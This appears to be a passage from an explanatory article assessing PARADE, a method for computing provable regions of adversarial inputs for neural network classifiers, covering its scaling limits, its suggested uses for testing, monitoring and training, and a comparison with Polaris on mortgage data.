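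These shares are so small mainly because there are so many dimensions. Even a very generous CIFAR-10 box, allowing four of the five levels for every value, would cover only one part in 10²⁹⁸ of the permitted set. The share therefore makes a region look less impressive than it is, while the raw count makes it look more impressive.

The region's share of the *adversarial* images would be more informative, but nobody knows how many of those there are. The 2020 draft does give a reason to expect that capturing most of them would be difficult. It considers a simplified case in which the adversarial set is a cube with sides of length σ inside a unit cube with d dimensions. A method draws uniform random points and uses them to place flat cuts, and each cut should keep at least a share v of the adversarial set. Even if every cut has exactly the right slope, the expected number of points needed per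 cut is, in the worst case,

n = 1 / ( σᵈ · (1 − v) ).

With 784 dimensions, σ = 0.9 and v = 0.9, that is about 10³⁷ points. The result applies only to methods that sample this way. PARADE's final version takes its cuts from the verifier's bounds instead, so it does not need these samples, but it has no guarantee about the share it keeps.

### What a tester or defender gains

Dimitrov presents the regions as summaries of a very large number of attacks and as a tool for assessing robustness. PARADE finds such summaries on small networks, but the published experiments don't test whether the regions help engineers find more faults, or fix them faster, than a list of attacks would.

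In principle, a region that covers a known share of the permitted images also shows that the network gets at least that share wrong. For images, a lower bound of one part in 10¹⁵⁷⁴ is useless in practice. A tester who wants the failure rate for random changes would learn more from a few thousand random draws, or from methods that try to cover the whole adversarial set with proven regions.

The 2020 draft also suggests using the regions to monitor a running system, by flagging any image that falls inside one. Such a monitor would raise few false alarms, because the network is known to misclassify everything in the region. But each region surrounds one photograph, so the monitor can't detect attacks on others. It would also miss most new attacks on the same photograph, because an image falls outside the region if even one pixel value is out of range. Dimitrov and colleagues don't report a test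 of this idea.

Their suggestion that regions could help train more robust networks is also untested. A region can supply any number of training images that fool the current network, but these images are all close together, and adversarial training already generates new attacks as the network changes. A region may be more useful after a repair than during one. If the developer could use the verifier to prove that the new network gives the correct class throughout the old region, this would show that the repair had removed the entire known fault, not just the sampled examples of it.

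The clearest practical result so far benefits attackers, who can use the centres of PARADE's boxes as stronger attacks on randomized smoothing.

Regions are easier to use when only a few inputs vary. The 2020 draft tests this on 20 mortgage records in which only the loan-to-value ratio and the interest could change, so anyone can plot each region as a flat shape and calculate its area exactly. Dimitrov and colleagues compared their early method with Polaris, an existing tool for finding input changes that would reverse a network's decision. With its more precise verifier, their method produced regions with a median area of 16.5 and took 396 seconds, compared with 7.9 and 329 seconds for Polaris. Their method started from a box drawn around Polaris's results, so the comparison doesn't show that it could have found these regions without Polaris.
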